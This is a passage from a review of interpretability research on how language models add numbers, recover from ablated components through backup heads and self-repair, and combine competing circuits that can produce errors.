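They found that the residual stream at a number's token is close to a linear function of nine quantities: the number a itself, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each pair of cosine and sine places the number on a circle that repeats after T steps. On the circle with period 10, for example, 6, 36 and 96 share a point. Combining this circle with the straight line for a gives a helix on which numbers ten apart lie directly above each other. The full representation combines the line with all four circles.

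To test whether the models use this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in a sum given to GPT-J, then inserted activity for the original number. At the most effective layer, the real activity raised the logit of the original answer by 8.34, and the nine-number helix raised it by 7.21. The nine largest directions of variation, which are not tied to any formula, raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial of the same size raised it by 3.09. The helix no longer had this effect when the researchers assigned the numbers to it in random order. Removing the helix from GPT-J's activity did about as much damage as removing all the activity at that position.

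In their account, attention heads copy the helices for the two numbers to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 convert it into logits. They call this the Clock algorithm, after the method Nanda and colleagues found in small networks.

However, they could not isolate the step that turns the helices for a and b into the helix for a + b. They suspect that the model multiplies cosines and sines, as in the original Clock, but did not observe this. A circle for a + b could also come from the Pizza algorithm, so finding one is not enough to identify the Clock. There is strong evidence that the model represents the inputs and the result as helices, but only weak evidence that it uses the Clock to compute one from the other.

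The account also fits Llama3.1-8B less well. The helix worked for that model's input numbers, but the helix for the sum had a smaller effect than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that Llama probably uses modified algorithms and that the Clock may be one method among several.

The researchers argue that a model would use circles because a straight line is too sensitive to noise. GPT-J's representations of the numbers from 0 to 99 fit a line very well (R² = 0.997). But when the researchers added numbers by their positions on that line, they got fewer than 20 percent of sums below 100 right, compared with more than 80 percent for GPT-J itself.

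### A circuit for each digit

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) propose in *Modular Arithmetic* that models compute the units, tens and hundreds digits of an answer in separate circuits. "Modular" here means made of separate parts. Their main evidence comes from Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and OLMo 2 7B. All three represent a three-digit number as one token, so the input doesn't force them to treat the digits separately.

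The researchers looked for MLP neurons whose activity depends on which digits are added at one position. A neuron that is similarly active for 157 + 431, 237 + 361 and 767 + 211 may belong to the units circuit, because the units calculation is 7 + 1 in each. Then they copied the activity of one circuit from one sum into another. If the units circuit is separate from the circuits for the other digits, copying its activity from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 = 578 should produce 573.

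In Llama 3 8B, the top answer changed exactly as intended in 51 percent of additions for the units circuit, 33 percent for the tens and 68.5 percent for the hundreds. The rates were 24, 15 and 33.5 percent in Llama 3 70B, and between 44 and 54 percent in OLMo 2 7B.

The circuits are only partly separate. When the researchers replaced the units circuit in Llama 3 8B, the original answer lost 79 percentage points of probability. The intended answer, with only the units digit changed, gained 31 points, and the answer with the tens digit changed as well gained 11. Other combinations of the two sums' digits gained about 8, so roughly 30 points must have gone to numbers that don't combine those digits. The circuits are also large. On average, about 60 percent of Llama 3 8B's MLP neurons per layer belonged to one of them.

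Baeumel and colleagues found the circuits using sums without carrying, and tested carrying separately. They copied the units circuit from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 makes 12, into 347 + 231, which equals 578. The probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582, so the circuit passed on the new last digit but mostly not the carried 1, which some other mechanism presumably handles.

### An addition module that works on circles

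*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 8 and 6 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February. Although it represents the months on a circle, it does not find the answer by moving six places round that circle. It uses the same mechanism for ordinary sums and for days of the week.

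*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a companion article from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes this mechanism as an addition module in layer 18 that works on several circles in parallel. For 6 + 8, the circle with period 2 gives a remainder of 0, while the circles with periods 5 and 10 each give 4. These remainders fit 14, but they also fit 4 and 24, so the model needs more information about size. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of the layer's MLP, that fall into separate clusters for the different periods. This comes closer than the helix paper to showing which neurons do the adding.

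To test causation, the researchers moved the module's output around all the circles at once, and the predicted month changed accordingly. They had to enlarge the circles to many times their natural size to get this effect. Goodfire acknowledges that this leaves the account incomplete. A signal that strong can show that later layers can read the circles, but not how much those layers depend on them in normal operation.

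The months also show why it is risky to infer a model's method from its representations. The model represents the months in a circle but does not use that circle to add. Kantamneni and Tegmark's patching experiments reduce the risk of this mistake for the numbers themselves, but not for the step from the inputs to the sum, which remains untraced.

### Where the descriptions agree and conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement may come from describing one computation at different levels. The remainders after division by 2 and 5 determine a number's last digit. For instance, 95 is odd and a multiple of 5, so it ends in 5. The circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 therefore contain the same information as the last-digit route in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The straight line and the circle with period 100 contain information about size. Neurons that take input from these circles and the line could seem to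 implement heuristics for odd results, multiples of 5 or results in the nineties.

Ameisen and colleagues say that their features broadly agree with the bag of heuristics and amount to high- and low-precision versions of the helix method. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that heuristic neurons are fragments of digit circuits. In a small exploratory check, they found a neuron for results from 900 to 999 in the hundreds circuit and one for even results in the units circuit. Zhou and colleagues reported a similar division in a fine-tuned GPT-2 in 2024. As *Close enough?* (2026) summarises their work, low-frequency features approximated the size of the answer and high-frequency ones handled the modular arithmetic. However, Zhou and colleagues assign the modular part to attention layers, while the other studies find that MLP layers do most of the adding.

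The two accounts are harder to reconcile on the last digit. The digit account treats it as one unit, whereas the circle account divides it into remainders that different neurons compute. An experiment could distinguish them by changing only the neurons for the remainder after division by 2. If the circle account is right, an answer of 95 should then change to a number ending in 0, which is even but still a multiple of 5. The digit account gives no reason to expect this.

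The descriptions also differ on carrying. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the estimate of the whole sum accounts for carries, while independent digit circuits need an additional mechanism to handle them. Both descriptions could be right, because they concern different models and numbers of different lengths.

The neuron counts conflict less than they seem to, because each study counted something different. Feucht and colleagues counted neurons shared by several tasks in one layer, Nikankin and colleagues counted those needed to keep the correct answer's logit high, and Baeumel and colleagues counted all those whose activity distinguishes digit calculations. A neuron can easily meet the last condition while contributing little to the answer.

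The two routes in Claude 3.5 Haiku split a task, in the sense defined earlier, because neither produces 95 alone. The digit circuits also split a task, because the units circuit cannot supply the tens digit. The circles in the helix account and in Goodfire's module split the task too, but they also overlap. A position on the circle with period 10 determines the remainders after division by 2 and 5, so the smaller circles are partly redundant. The Goodfire researchers think the smaller circles make up for the imprecision of the large ones. For example, 17 lies very close to 16 and 18 on the circle with period 100, and knowing that the number is odd rules out both.

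The bag of heuristics also mixes neurons that supply different information, such as one for a range and one for a remainder, with neurons whose patterns overlap and can partly replace each other. Some neurons fail to respond to problems that fit their pattern. Like a Pizza circle on its weak inputs, such a neuron then fails to support the right answer but doesn't necessarily support a particular wrong one.

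None of these studies shows rival rules inside one model, but they were not well placed to find any. Nikankin and colleagues looked for their circuits only in problems that the models answered correctly, and Kantamneni and Tegmark restricted their patching experiments in the same way. (Both papers examine errors separately, and a later section discusses error patterns in addition.)

### Different circuits for different sums

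The accounts above mostly concern numbers of two or three digits. In *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024) asked whether one model uses the same circuit to add numbers of different lengths. They tested Gemma-2-2b, a small model from Google, on pairs of numbers with one to eight digits each, covering all 64 combinations of lengths. Each prompt began with two worked examples of the same kind.

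Accuracy fell as the numbers grew longer and was higher when the longer number came first. Based on this pattern, the researchers divided the sums into three groups: those with equally long numbers, those with a single-digit number, and the rest. They then used activation patching to measure how much each attention head mattered for each combination of lengths.

Sums within a group mostly depended on similar heads, and these heads differed sharply between groups. When the numbers were equally long, most of the influential heads were in layers 14 to 17. When one number had a single digit, the influential heads were concentrated in two places, the early layers and the later ones. For the remaining sums, the influential heads were spread through the model and included many from the other two groups. Sun and colleagues interpret this as the model using the other groups' circuits together. They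 call a sharp change between groups an "algorithmic phase transition".

The evidence does not justify that name. The researchers patched only attention heads, on the assumption that heads carry out algorithms and MLP layers mainly retrieve facts. The other studies of addition suggest instead that heads move the numbers into place and MLP layers do most of the calculation. Gemma models also read each digit as a separate token, so a longer number occupies more positions, and the model may need different heads to collect its digits even if the later calculation stays the same. The experiment shows that different parts of the model matter for different sums, but not that the model follows different steps.

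Even so, the result makes it risky to say that a model has one method of addition. A circuit found with two-digit sums may not be the one that matters for eight-digit sums. The tokeniser alone can change what the model has to compute. Baeumel and colleagues examined Gemma 2 9B, which also writes its answers one digit at a time, and found a large circuit for the hundreds digit, a much smaller one for the tens, and none for the units. When the model writes the hundreds digit, it needs only that digit and can leave the rest for later steps.

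*Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that in models trained on addition from scratch, the tokeniser determines whether circular number representations emerge. When each number is a single token, several strategies work, and the resulting representation depends on the optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights. It is therefore safer to limit claims about an addition circuit to a particular model, tokeniser and range of sums.

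### How far the evidence extends

All the pretrained language models in these studies of addition date from 2024 or earlier, and GPT-J dates from 2021. Most have between 2 and 9 billion parameters. The largest with a published size is Llama 3 70B, where the digit interventions worked less often than in the 8B version. The only commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was already a lightweight one when Anthropic released it two years ago. None of the studies examines a current frontier model, and since the older models vary, newer ones may not add in the same way.

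The studies also examine answers that a model gives directly, without writing out intermediate steps. Current models can write out these steps or pass a calculation to a program. Claude 3.5 Haiku reuses its addition features in citations and tables, which suggests that models may still use something like these routes for each small step. But a wrong final answer could then also come from choosing the wrong steps or miscopying a number, and an account of how the model adds two numbers would not explain those errors.

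## Backup parts, shared parts and the limits of calling routes separate

Much of the evidence about addition came from removing or replacing components and measuring how the answer changed. If a model has two routes to an answer, removing one should do little damage. Researchers have found many cases where removing an apparently important component does little damage, but a second route is only one possible explanation. Even when two sets of components can each produce the answer alone, they may share most of their components.

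### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, completes sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. If Mary and John go to a store and the next clause begins "John gave a drink to", the right answer is Mary. Across 100,000 examples, the model preferred the right name 99.3 percent of the time, by an average margin of 3.56.

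The circuit they found has 26 heads. Some of them detect that John appears twice, and others use this to turn the attention of later heads away from John. The name-mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. The circuit also includes two "negative" name movers, which lower the logit of the name they attend to.

To check whether they had missed any copies, Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers at once, replacing their output with its average over similar sentences about three unrelated people. The margin fell by only 5 percent because other heads now copied the name. The researchers called the eight with the largest effect backup name movers.

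The eight backup heads behaved differently from one another in the intact model. Four acted much like name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, one mostly copied John, and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses. A head that fills in correctly on these sentences may therefore do something different on others.

The backups seem to depend on the same earlier components as the name movers. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally receive, and the backup heads began to copy names too. They also report text on which the backup heads copy names without any ablation. Both kinds of head seem to respond to the same signal from earlier layers, so the route seems to split only at its last step. By Marr's distinction between steps and parts, a backup head that copies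 the same name in response to the same signal is a second part for the same algorithm, rather than a second algorithm.

### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

The direct effect of a component is the term it adds to the correct answer's logit, as in the sum described in the first section. Its total effect is the change in that logit when researchers ablate the component and let all the later ones recompute their outputs. If nothing later responded to the ablation, the logit would fall by exactly the direct effect. When it falls by less, the difference is called self-repair:

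self-repair = direct effect − fall in the logit after ablation

In Rushing and Nanda's example, a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, so the self-repair is 0.3. This calculation assumes that whatever replaces the head's output itself adds roughly nothing to the logit.

An invented example shows why the total alone does not reveal a second route. Suppose that researchers remove head A, and that two later components respond:

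| Source of the correct logit | Intact model | Head A removed |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Head B | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| MLP layer M | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Everything else | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Total | 7.4 | 6.9 |

Head A has a direct effect of 2 on the answer's logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.5, so the self-repair is 1.5. Head B accounts for 1.0 of this by taking over part of head A's role. Layer M accounts for the other 0.5 because it was lowering the logit and lowers it less once head A is gone. Only the change in head B suggests another way of producing the answer.

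In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found both kinds of response in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced one layer's output at a time with that layer's output from other prompts. In their examples, ablating one attention layer in this way made a later one contribute more, while the remaining attention layers hardly changed. They called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one. Late MLP layers that normally lowered the leading token's logit also lowered it less after the ablation.

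In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit, in proportions that changed with depth. Compensation followed the size of the removed effect most closely at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit explained 92 percent of the variance. But almost all of the compensation there came from MLP layers lowering the answer's logit less. The paper's strongest statistical result is therefore mostly evidence of this weaker suppression, and the evidence for one attention layer replacing another comes from earlier layers.

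Wang and colleagues had guessed that backup heads result from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout and shows the same behaviour, so dropout is not necessary. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many heads can do certain jobs, and that the first head to do a job leaves a signal that the job is done. Removing that head would also remove the signal, so a later head would do the job instead. This explanation fits the name movers, but the researchers say that some other well-known heads, such as those that continue repeated sequences, do not seem to have replacements.

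Rushing and Nanda also measured self-repair on ordinary text by removing single heads in several families of models. Many heads in later layers showed it, but it was only partial on average. It also varied greatly from one token to the next, whereas a dependable spare route would give steadier results. For some heads, the direct effect had no clear relation to what happened after the ablation, and on some tokens the correct logit rose.

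### How much self-repair is a by-product

Part of this compensation happens without any head or neuron responding. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so the rescaling before the unembedding divides it by a smaller number, which makes the remaining contributions larger. If this increased them by 2 percent in the example above, the final logit would be 7.04 instead of 6.9. The effect matters most for heads with small contributions. With the same increase, removing a head that adds 0.2 to a logit of 10 would leave a logit of 9.8 × 1.02, or almost exactly 10, so the head would seem almost irrelevant.

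Rushing and Nanda checked this on the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effects. Replacing the head's output with its output from other text shrank the factor on 91 percent of those tokens, and replacing it with zeros shrank the factor on all of them. Across models, they estimate that this rescaling could make up for around 30 percent of a head's direct effect, though they call the figure a rough indication.

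The final rescaling cannot explain everything, however. McGrath and colleagues observed one later attention layer's contribution grow while the others stayed the same, which rescaling would not cause because it strengthens all the remaining contributions in the same proportion. Rescaling also multiplies all the logits by the same factor, apart from any fixed bias terms, so it cannot change which token has the highest logit and cannot be why a model still gives the right answer after an ablation.

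Reduced opposition is harder to distinguish from a real backup because it also comes from particular components. Rushing and Nanda traced some of it to small sets of neurons that lower the correct token's logit in the intact model and lower it less after the ablation. The neurons involved differ between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no single neuron ranked among the top ten compensating neurons on more than 16 percent of the tokens.

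More recent work suggests that such opposition is common even in intact models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the directions in which different layers change the residual stream, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the similarity between neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, so each layer tended to partly undo the previous layer's change. This pattern was absent early in pretraining and grew stronger as training continued.

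The researchers also changed the strength of one layer's contribution and found that the next layer adjusted its correction to match. If a layer cancels part of the previous layer's output, ablating that previous layer would produce what looks like self-repair, even if the model has no alternative route. But this pattern does not appear in GPT-2, so it cannot explain the original backup heads.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) similarly argues that, in the name task itself, the opposition is already present in the intact model as a counterweight, and that earlier studies mostly located the compensating components only after a deletion. All seven heads that it could test and that followed its proposed law were counterweights.

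Both processes can occur together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed, one after another, ten heads of Pythia-410M that retrieve information from earlier in the text. As more heads were removed, the backup heads contributed more and the opposing heads contributed less, until almost no opposition remained. Cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to the backup heads did not produce the backup response. The backup heads must therefore be responding to something else that the removal changes, not just to a missing input.

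Further training can also change the amount of self-repair. In an initial investigation of one name-mover head, *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that self-repair for that head grew steadily during fine-tuning on the name task and then shifted abruptly.

The backup heads in GPT-2 small are good evidence that a model can have spare parts, because Wang and colleagues identified the heads that took over and examined what those heads copied. A small drop after an ablation is much weaker evidence by itself.

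### A shared core in BERT

In small networks that grok, separate circuits seem to compete until one wins. In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) tested whether this also happens in the language model BERT, which they had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another.

A model can do well on this task by answering that the first sentence implies the second whenever they share most of their words. To test for this heuristic, the researchers used HANS, a set of examples on which such heuristics fail. "The doctor advised the president" does not imply "The president advised the doctor", although the words are the same. Similarly, "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not imply "The actor ran". A model that relies only on shared words or phrases would get nearly all of these examples wrong.

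Bhaskar and colleagues froze the fine-tuned model and pruned it. They used optimisation to choose which attention heads and MLP layers to keep, so that the remaining subnetwork's predictions stayed close to the full model's. They replaced the activity of each removed component with its average. They repeated the search with 12 random seeds, which gave 12 subnetworks of the same model.

All 12 subnetworks, each with half of the components removed, stayed within 3 percent of the full model's accuracy on familiar examples. On the "if" sentences, their accuracy ranged from 4.1 to 50.2 percent, while the full model scored 33.0 percent. The subnetworks also had different strengths. The one that scored 50.2 percent on the "if" sentences scored only 19.5 percent on sentences with swapped subject and object. Another scored 18.0 percent on the "if" sentences and 41.4 percent on the swapped sentences.

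With 70 percent of the components removed, the subnetworks still got 74 to 76 percent of familiar examples right, but almost none of them generalised to any of the difficult cases. So a single trained model contains subnetworks that score similarly in ordinary tests but fail on different inputs, much as separate copies of a model do.

BERT may contain several competing routes. If it does, the subnetworks that generalise should use different components from those that do not. The smallest subnetwork that matches the model's accuracy should also shrink as the model learns to generalise, as it did in Merrill and colleagues' experiment with sparse parity.

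Neither prediction held. Nine attention heads appeared in every subnetwork, including the ones that did not generalise at all. If the pruning had chosen heads at random, the 12 smaller subnetworks alone would be expected to share fewer than 0.0001 heads. The same nine heads appeared in the subnetworks from just before the model began to generalise. As the model improved on HANS, the subnetwork needed to match its performance there grew sharply, while the one needed for familiar examples stayed about the same size.

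Bhaskar and colleagues call the nine heads the heuristic core. Four of them attend to words that appear in both sentences, and most of the others attend to neighbouring words or to the marker between the sentences. BERT fine-tuned to recognise paraphrased questions had a similar core of eight heads, five of which were also in the first core. These heads may detect repeated words before fine-tuning, although the researchers did not test this.

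If the core were a separate, unsound route, removing it should leave the sound route intact. In fact, removing some of the core heads badly damaged generalisation:

| Heads removed | Familiar examples (% correct) | Subject and object swapped (% correct) | "If" sentences (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 86.7 | 33.0 |
| One head outside the core (average) | 83.2 | 86.2 | 33.5 |
| Layer 4, head 0 | 82.9 | 45.4 | 21.2 |
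| Three core heads from layers 2 to 4 | 80.4 | 3.6 | 20.1 |
| Layer 10, head 10 | 81.5 | 84.7 | 41.1 |

Bhaskar and colleagues prefer the explanation that the model first learns to detect simple features, such as repeated words, and then adds heads that use those features to apply a better rule. Some core heads fit this account less well. Removing head 10 in layer 10 improved accuracy on the "if" sentences, as we would expect if that head mainly supported the heuristic.

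The result counts strongly against fully separate routes, but rules can share components and still compete. For example, a heuristic and a better rule could both use the heads that detect repeated words, then push the logits in opposite directions. The pruning also treated each component as a whole and never removed an MLP layer, so it could not show whether different routes use different neurons within those layers.

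The difference from grokking may come from the tasks. Knowing which words two sentences share helps in comparing their meanings, whereas stored answers to particular sums don't help in computing new ones. Bhaskar and colleagues found broadly similar results in RoBERTa and GPT-2. Those models are also small by current standards, and they warn that models with 7 billion or more parameters may learn to generalise differently.

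### Different circuits for examples of one task

BERT's subnetworks all had to handle the same examples. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, asked whether a model uses different circuits for different examples of one task. Standard methods for finding circuits cannot reveal this because they return one circuit, whatever the dataset contains. They score how much each connection between components matters for each example, average the scores over the dataset, and keep the highest-ranked connections.

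To show the problem, the researchers mixed two tasks in one dataset for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One was addition. In the other, called entity binding, the model reads which object is in which box and then must name the contents of one box. They kept the top 5 percent of connections and measured the circuit's faithfulness, which is 1 if the circuit alone preserves the model's full margin and 0 if it does no better than a fully ablated model.

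The addition circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on the boxes. The box circuit scored 0.60 on the boxes and 0.12 on addition. The circuit from the mixed dataset scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, so one could not tell from these scores that it combined two mechanisms. It shared 15 percent of its connections with only the addition circuit, 55 percent with only the box circuit and 28 percent with both.

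Rai and colleagues then looked for the same kind of mixture within single tasks. They made 32 variants of four tasks, changing details such as the number of people in the name sentences or the position of the queried box. For each pair of related variants, they tested whether the circuit found on one also worked on the other. Across three models with up to 8 billion parameters, this gave 136 pairs:

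- In 43 pairs, each circuit worked on the other variant.
- In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did.
- In 7 pairs, neither did.

The last group is the best evidence for different mechanisms. Four of these pairs came from the name task and three from the box task, while addition and the completion of repeated sequences produced none. The one-way results are ambiguous because one circuit may contain the other, but some of the differences were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first item in a list scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

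The method in the paper's title adds one step to the usual procedure, which is to group the examples by which connections matter for each. It then finds a separate circuit for every group. When applied to GPT-2 small on a mixture of name sentences and repeated sequences, it produced seven groups, each with examples from only one task.

The method also worked fairly well on the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred. All the name examples and 87 to 99 percent of the box examples fell into groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50 percent for random groups. But the circuits found for these groups clearly divided the variants in only four of the seven cases, and random groups showed a division in two cases. For the other 129 pairs, the method did not consistently find more structure than random grouping. The researchers also gave it the number of variants in advance in these within-task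 tests. The results support treating the groups only as hypotheses to investigate, as the researchers do.

These findings contradict *The Heuristic Core* less than they may seem to, because even the circuits that most clearly used different mechanisms had most of their connections in common. Among the pairs where neither circuit transferred, the median overlap was 0.45, measured as the number of connections the circuits shared divided by the number found in at least one of the two. If the two circuits are the same size, each shares about 62 percent of its connections with the other. For pairs that transferred in both directions, that share was about 70 percent.

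A model that uses different circuits for different examples doesn't necessarily run them together on the same input, and one circuit can outweigh another only when both are active. Different connections may also carry out the same steps, as in Sun and colleagues' results on addition. For example, finding the eighth item in a list could require different attention heads than finding the first, even if the procedure is the same.

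### When several circuits pass the same test

Every study in this section depends on some test of whether a set of components explains the model well. Faithfulness is the most common test, but a circuit can pass it and still leave out a route. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model that runs two identical circuits side by side. Either circuit is enough to produce the right answer, so each looks like a full explanation when tested alone.

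They therefore proposed a completeness test, which removes the same components from the circuit and from the whole model and checks whether both respond alike. Their 26-head circuit reached 87 percent of the model's margin. But it had missed something substantial. When they searched for removals that would expose a difference, they found some that made the circuit's margin and the model's differ by as much as 3.09, compared with an original margin of 3.56.

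The opposite problem is that a test may accept too many circuits. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough that they could list every possible circuit and run each with the rest of the network deleted. Of these, 85 computed XOR perfectly. A circuit's neurons had an average of 536 consistent interpretations as logic gates.

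Starting from the algorithm did not solve the problem. XOR has several formulas, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". The researchers took two candidate algorithms and changed neurons' activity to find neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. Both algorithms passed this stricter test perfectly, in 159 different ways altogether.

The 85 circuits in the network with six hidden neurons must overlap heavily, and many differ only in which components they include, so they should not be counted as 85 algorithms running in parallel. Running a circuit alone shows that it could produce the behaviour, but the intact network may produce it in another way. Likewise, the 12 BERT subnetworks show what remains after different cuts and should not be counted as 12 routes. Bhaskar and colleagues pruned whole heads and layers partly because earlier work had shown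 that pruning individual weights can create subnetworks that behave entirely differently from the original model.

In these experiments, the median number of accepted circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the number of neurons per hidden layer rose from two to five. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left less spare capacity. Language models learn a great many tasks, so the problem could be milder in them. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Rai and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Chen and colleagues showing that several circuits with little overlap can support the same task in language models.

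Choosing the simplest circuit is not a convincing solution. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation, and they ask why one extra neuron should rule out a different account. They also consider the view that an explanation need not be unique if it predicts and controls the model's behaviour well. That may be enough for some purposes, but it helps less in explaining failures on new inputs, because two explanations can agree on every tested input and disagree elsewhere.

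They see more promise in stricter tests, including one that requires researchers to explain why the components outside the circuit do not matter. Researchers using such tests still have to account for pathways that are dormant until an intervention activates them, a danger Makelov and colleagues pointed out in 2023. Some of the backup name movers may be an example, since they contribute little to the answer on these sentences until researchers remove the name movers.

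An XOR network has only four possible inputs, apart from a little added noise, so no new input can show which of two circuits it is using. Language models can be tested on many more inputs, including sentences like those in HANS, where a word-overlap rule and a better rule give different answers. But the model's answer shows only which rule prevailed, and the other may have contributed nothing. To show that both rules were active, researchers also have to measure what each rule's components add to the logits on the same input.

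## How competing routes produce errors

When two rules are active on the same input, the answer depends on how much each adds to the logits. The margin between the correct answer and its strongest rival is a sum of the components' contributions, and grouping these by route gives

margin = v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ + r

Here vᵢ is route i's vote, or how much its components raise the correct answer's score relative to the rival's, and r is the contribution of everything outside the routes. The model answers wrongly when the sum is negative. Grouping components into routes is partly a judgement call because routes can share components, as the BERT subnetworks did.

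In an invented example, a sound route adds 1.5 to the correct answer's margin, a heuristic subtracts 1.2, and nothing else contributes. The margin is 0.3, so the model answers correctly. A slightly different wording reduces the sound route's contribution to 1.1, and the margin becomes −0.1. With only two candidate answers, the probability of the correct one falls modestly, from 57 to 48 percent, but a model that always gives its most likely answer now gets the question wrong. On another question, where the heuristic adds 2, a rewording with the same effect lowers the margin from 3.5 to 3.1 and the answer stays the same. Small changes in wording therefore matter mainly where the routes disagree and their contributions nearly cancel.

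Different routes can also add support to the same answer. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses two routes to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". One goes from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, and the other is a shortcut that also supports Austin. When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model answered Sacramento, which shows that the two-step route affects the answer. Because both routes support Austin on the original prompt, the answer alone would not reveal that there are two.

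### One faulty rule

A model can make errors without having competing routes. If it follows a single faulty rule, it fails wherever that rule gives the wrong answer, so anyone who knows the rule can predict where the errors will be.

In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) propose such a rule for addition. They tested Mistral-7B, two sizes of Gemma 2, and Llama 3 8B on sums of two to eleven three-digit numbers. Mistral and Gemma write their answers one digit at a time, starting from the left. Carries come from the right, so the models have to anticipate them.

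Under the proposed rule, models predict each carry from the next column alone. Let t be the sum of the digits in that column, and let m be the largest carry that could come into it. The true carry out of it must lie between t/10 and (t + m)/10, both rounded down. If these two values are equal, the rule uses that value. Otherwise, it picks one of the two at random.

For two numbers, m is 1. In 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13, so they produce a carry whatever the units are, and the rule correctly gives 4 as the first digit. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, so whether there is a carry depends on the units. The rule ignores the units and gives 3 or 4 with equal probability. (The answer is 402.)

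Baeumel and colleagues wrote sets of 100 two-number sums for each type of carry. The table shows how often three of the models got the first digit right, in percent:

| Type of sum | Example | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| Carry from the units stops at the tens | 236 + 125 | 100 | 99 | 96 |
| Carry comes directly from the tens | 252 + 163 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
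| Tens add up to 9, with a carry from the units | 246 + 155 | 77 | 94 | 68 |
| Tens add up to 9, with no carry | 256 + 142 | 71 | 80 | 75 |

Nearly all the errors are in the last two rows, where one column of lookahead is not enough.

The rule also predicts that accuracy will fall as more numbers are added. With four numbers, the carry into the tens can be as large as 3, so 9 of the 37 possible tens sums leave the next carry uncertain. The predicted accuracy on the first digit falls from 97.4 percent for two numbers to 87.8 percent for four and 54 percent for eleven. Mistral and Gemma's measured accuracy followed this decline closely, but was lower than predicted for sums of about eight to ten numbers. Baeumel and colleagues suspect that the models saw few sums that long in training.

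They describe the rule as an upper limit on accuracy, but the evidence for that is weaker. The 97.4 percent figure holds only if all 19 possible tens sums are equally common. But 9 is the most common sum of two random digits, so the rule would get only about 95 percent right. Gemma 2 9B scored 98.8 percent, above both figures, without a worked example in the prompt.

The last two rows of the table also suggest that the models use more information than the rule allows. A model with no information about the units would average 50 percent over those two rows, even if it were biased toward carrying, because the bias would help in one row as much as it hurt in the other. The averages were 74 percent for Mistral, 87 percent for Gemma 2 9B and about 72 percent for Gemma 2 2B. A simple probe also recovered the units digit of the answer from Mistral and Gemma 2 9B slightly more accurately than guessing,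 though its accuracy never exceeded 24 percent. The first digit seems to depend mainly on one-digit lookahead and, to a lesser extent, on weaker information about the units.

An intervention supports the main part of the account. In Gemma 2 9B, the researchers copied the tens circuit's activity from 347 + 482, where the tens produce a carry, into 347 + 231, where they do not. The probability of the original first digit, 5, fell by 49.6 percentage points, and the probability of 6 rose by 48.8 points.

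Llama 3 8B writes three digits at once and got nearly all three-digit sums right. It had the same difficulty with six-digit numbers, which it writes in two steps, and so did the larger Llama 3 70B. The last digit of its first step was right in 79 percent of sums without carries, 67 percent of sums with a carry from the next column, and 48 percent of sums where the carry came from further away.

A shared rule like this makes models fail on the same kinds of input, so it cannot explain why similar copies of a model fail on different kinds.

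### Many unreliable components

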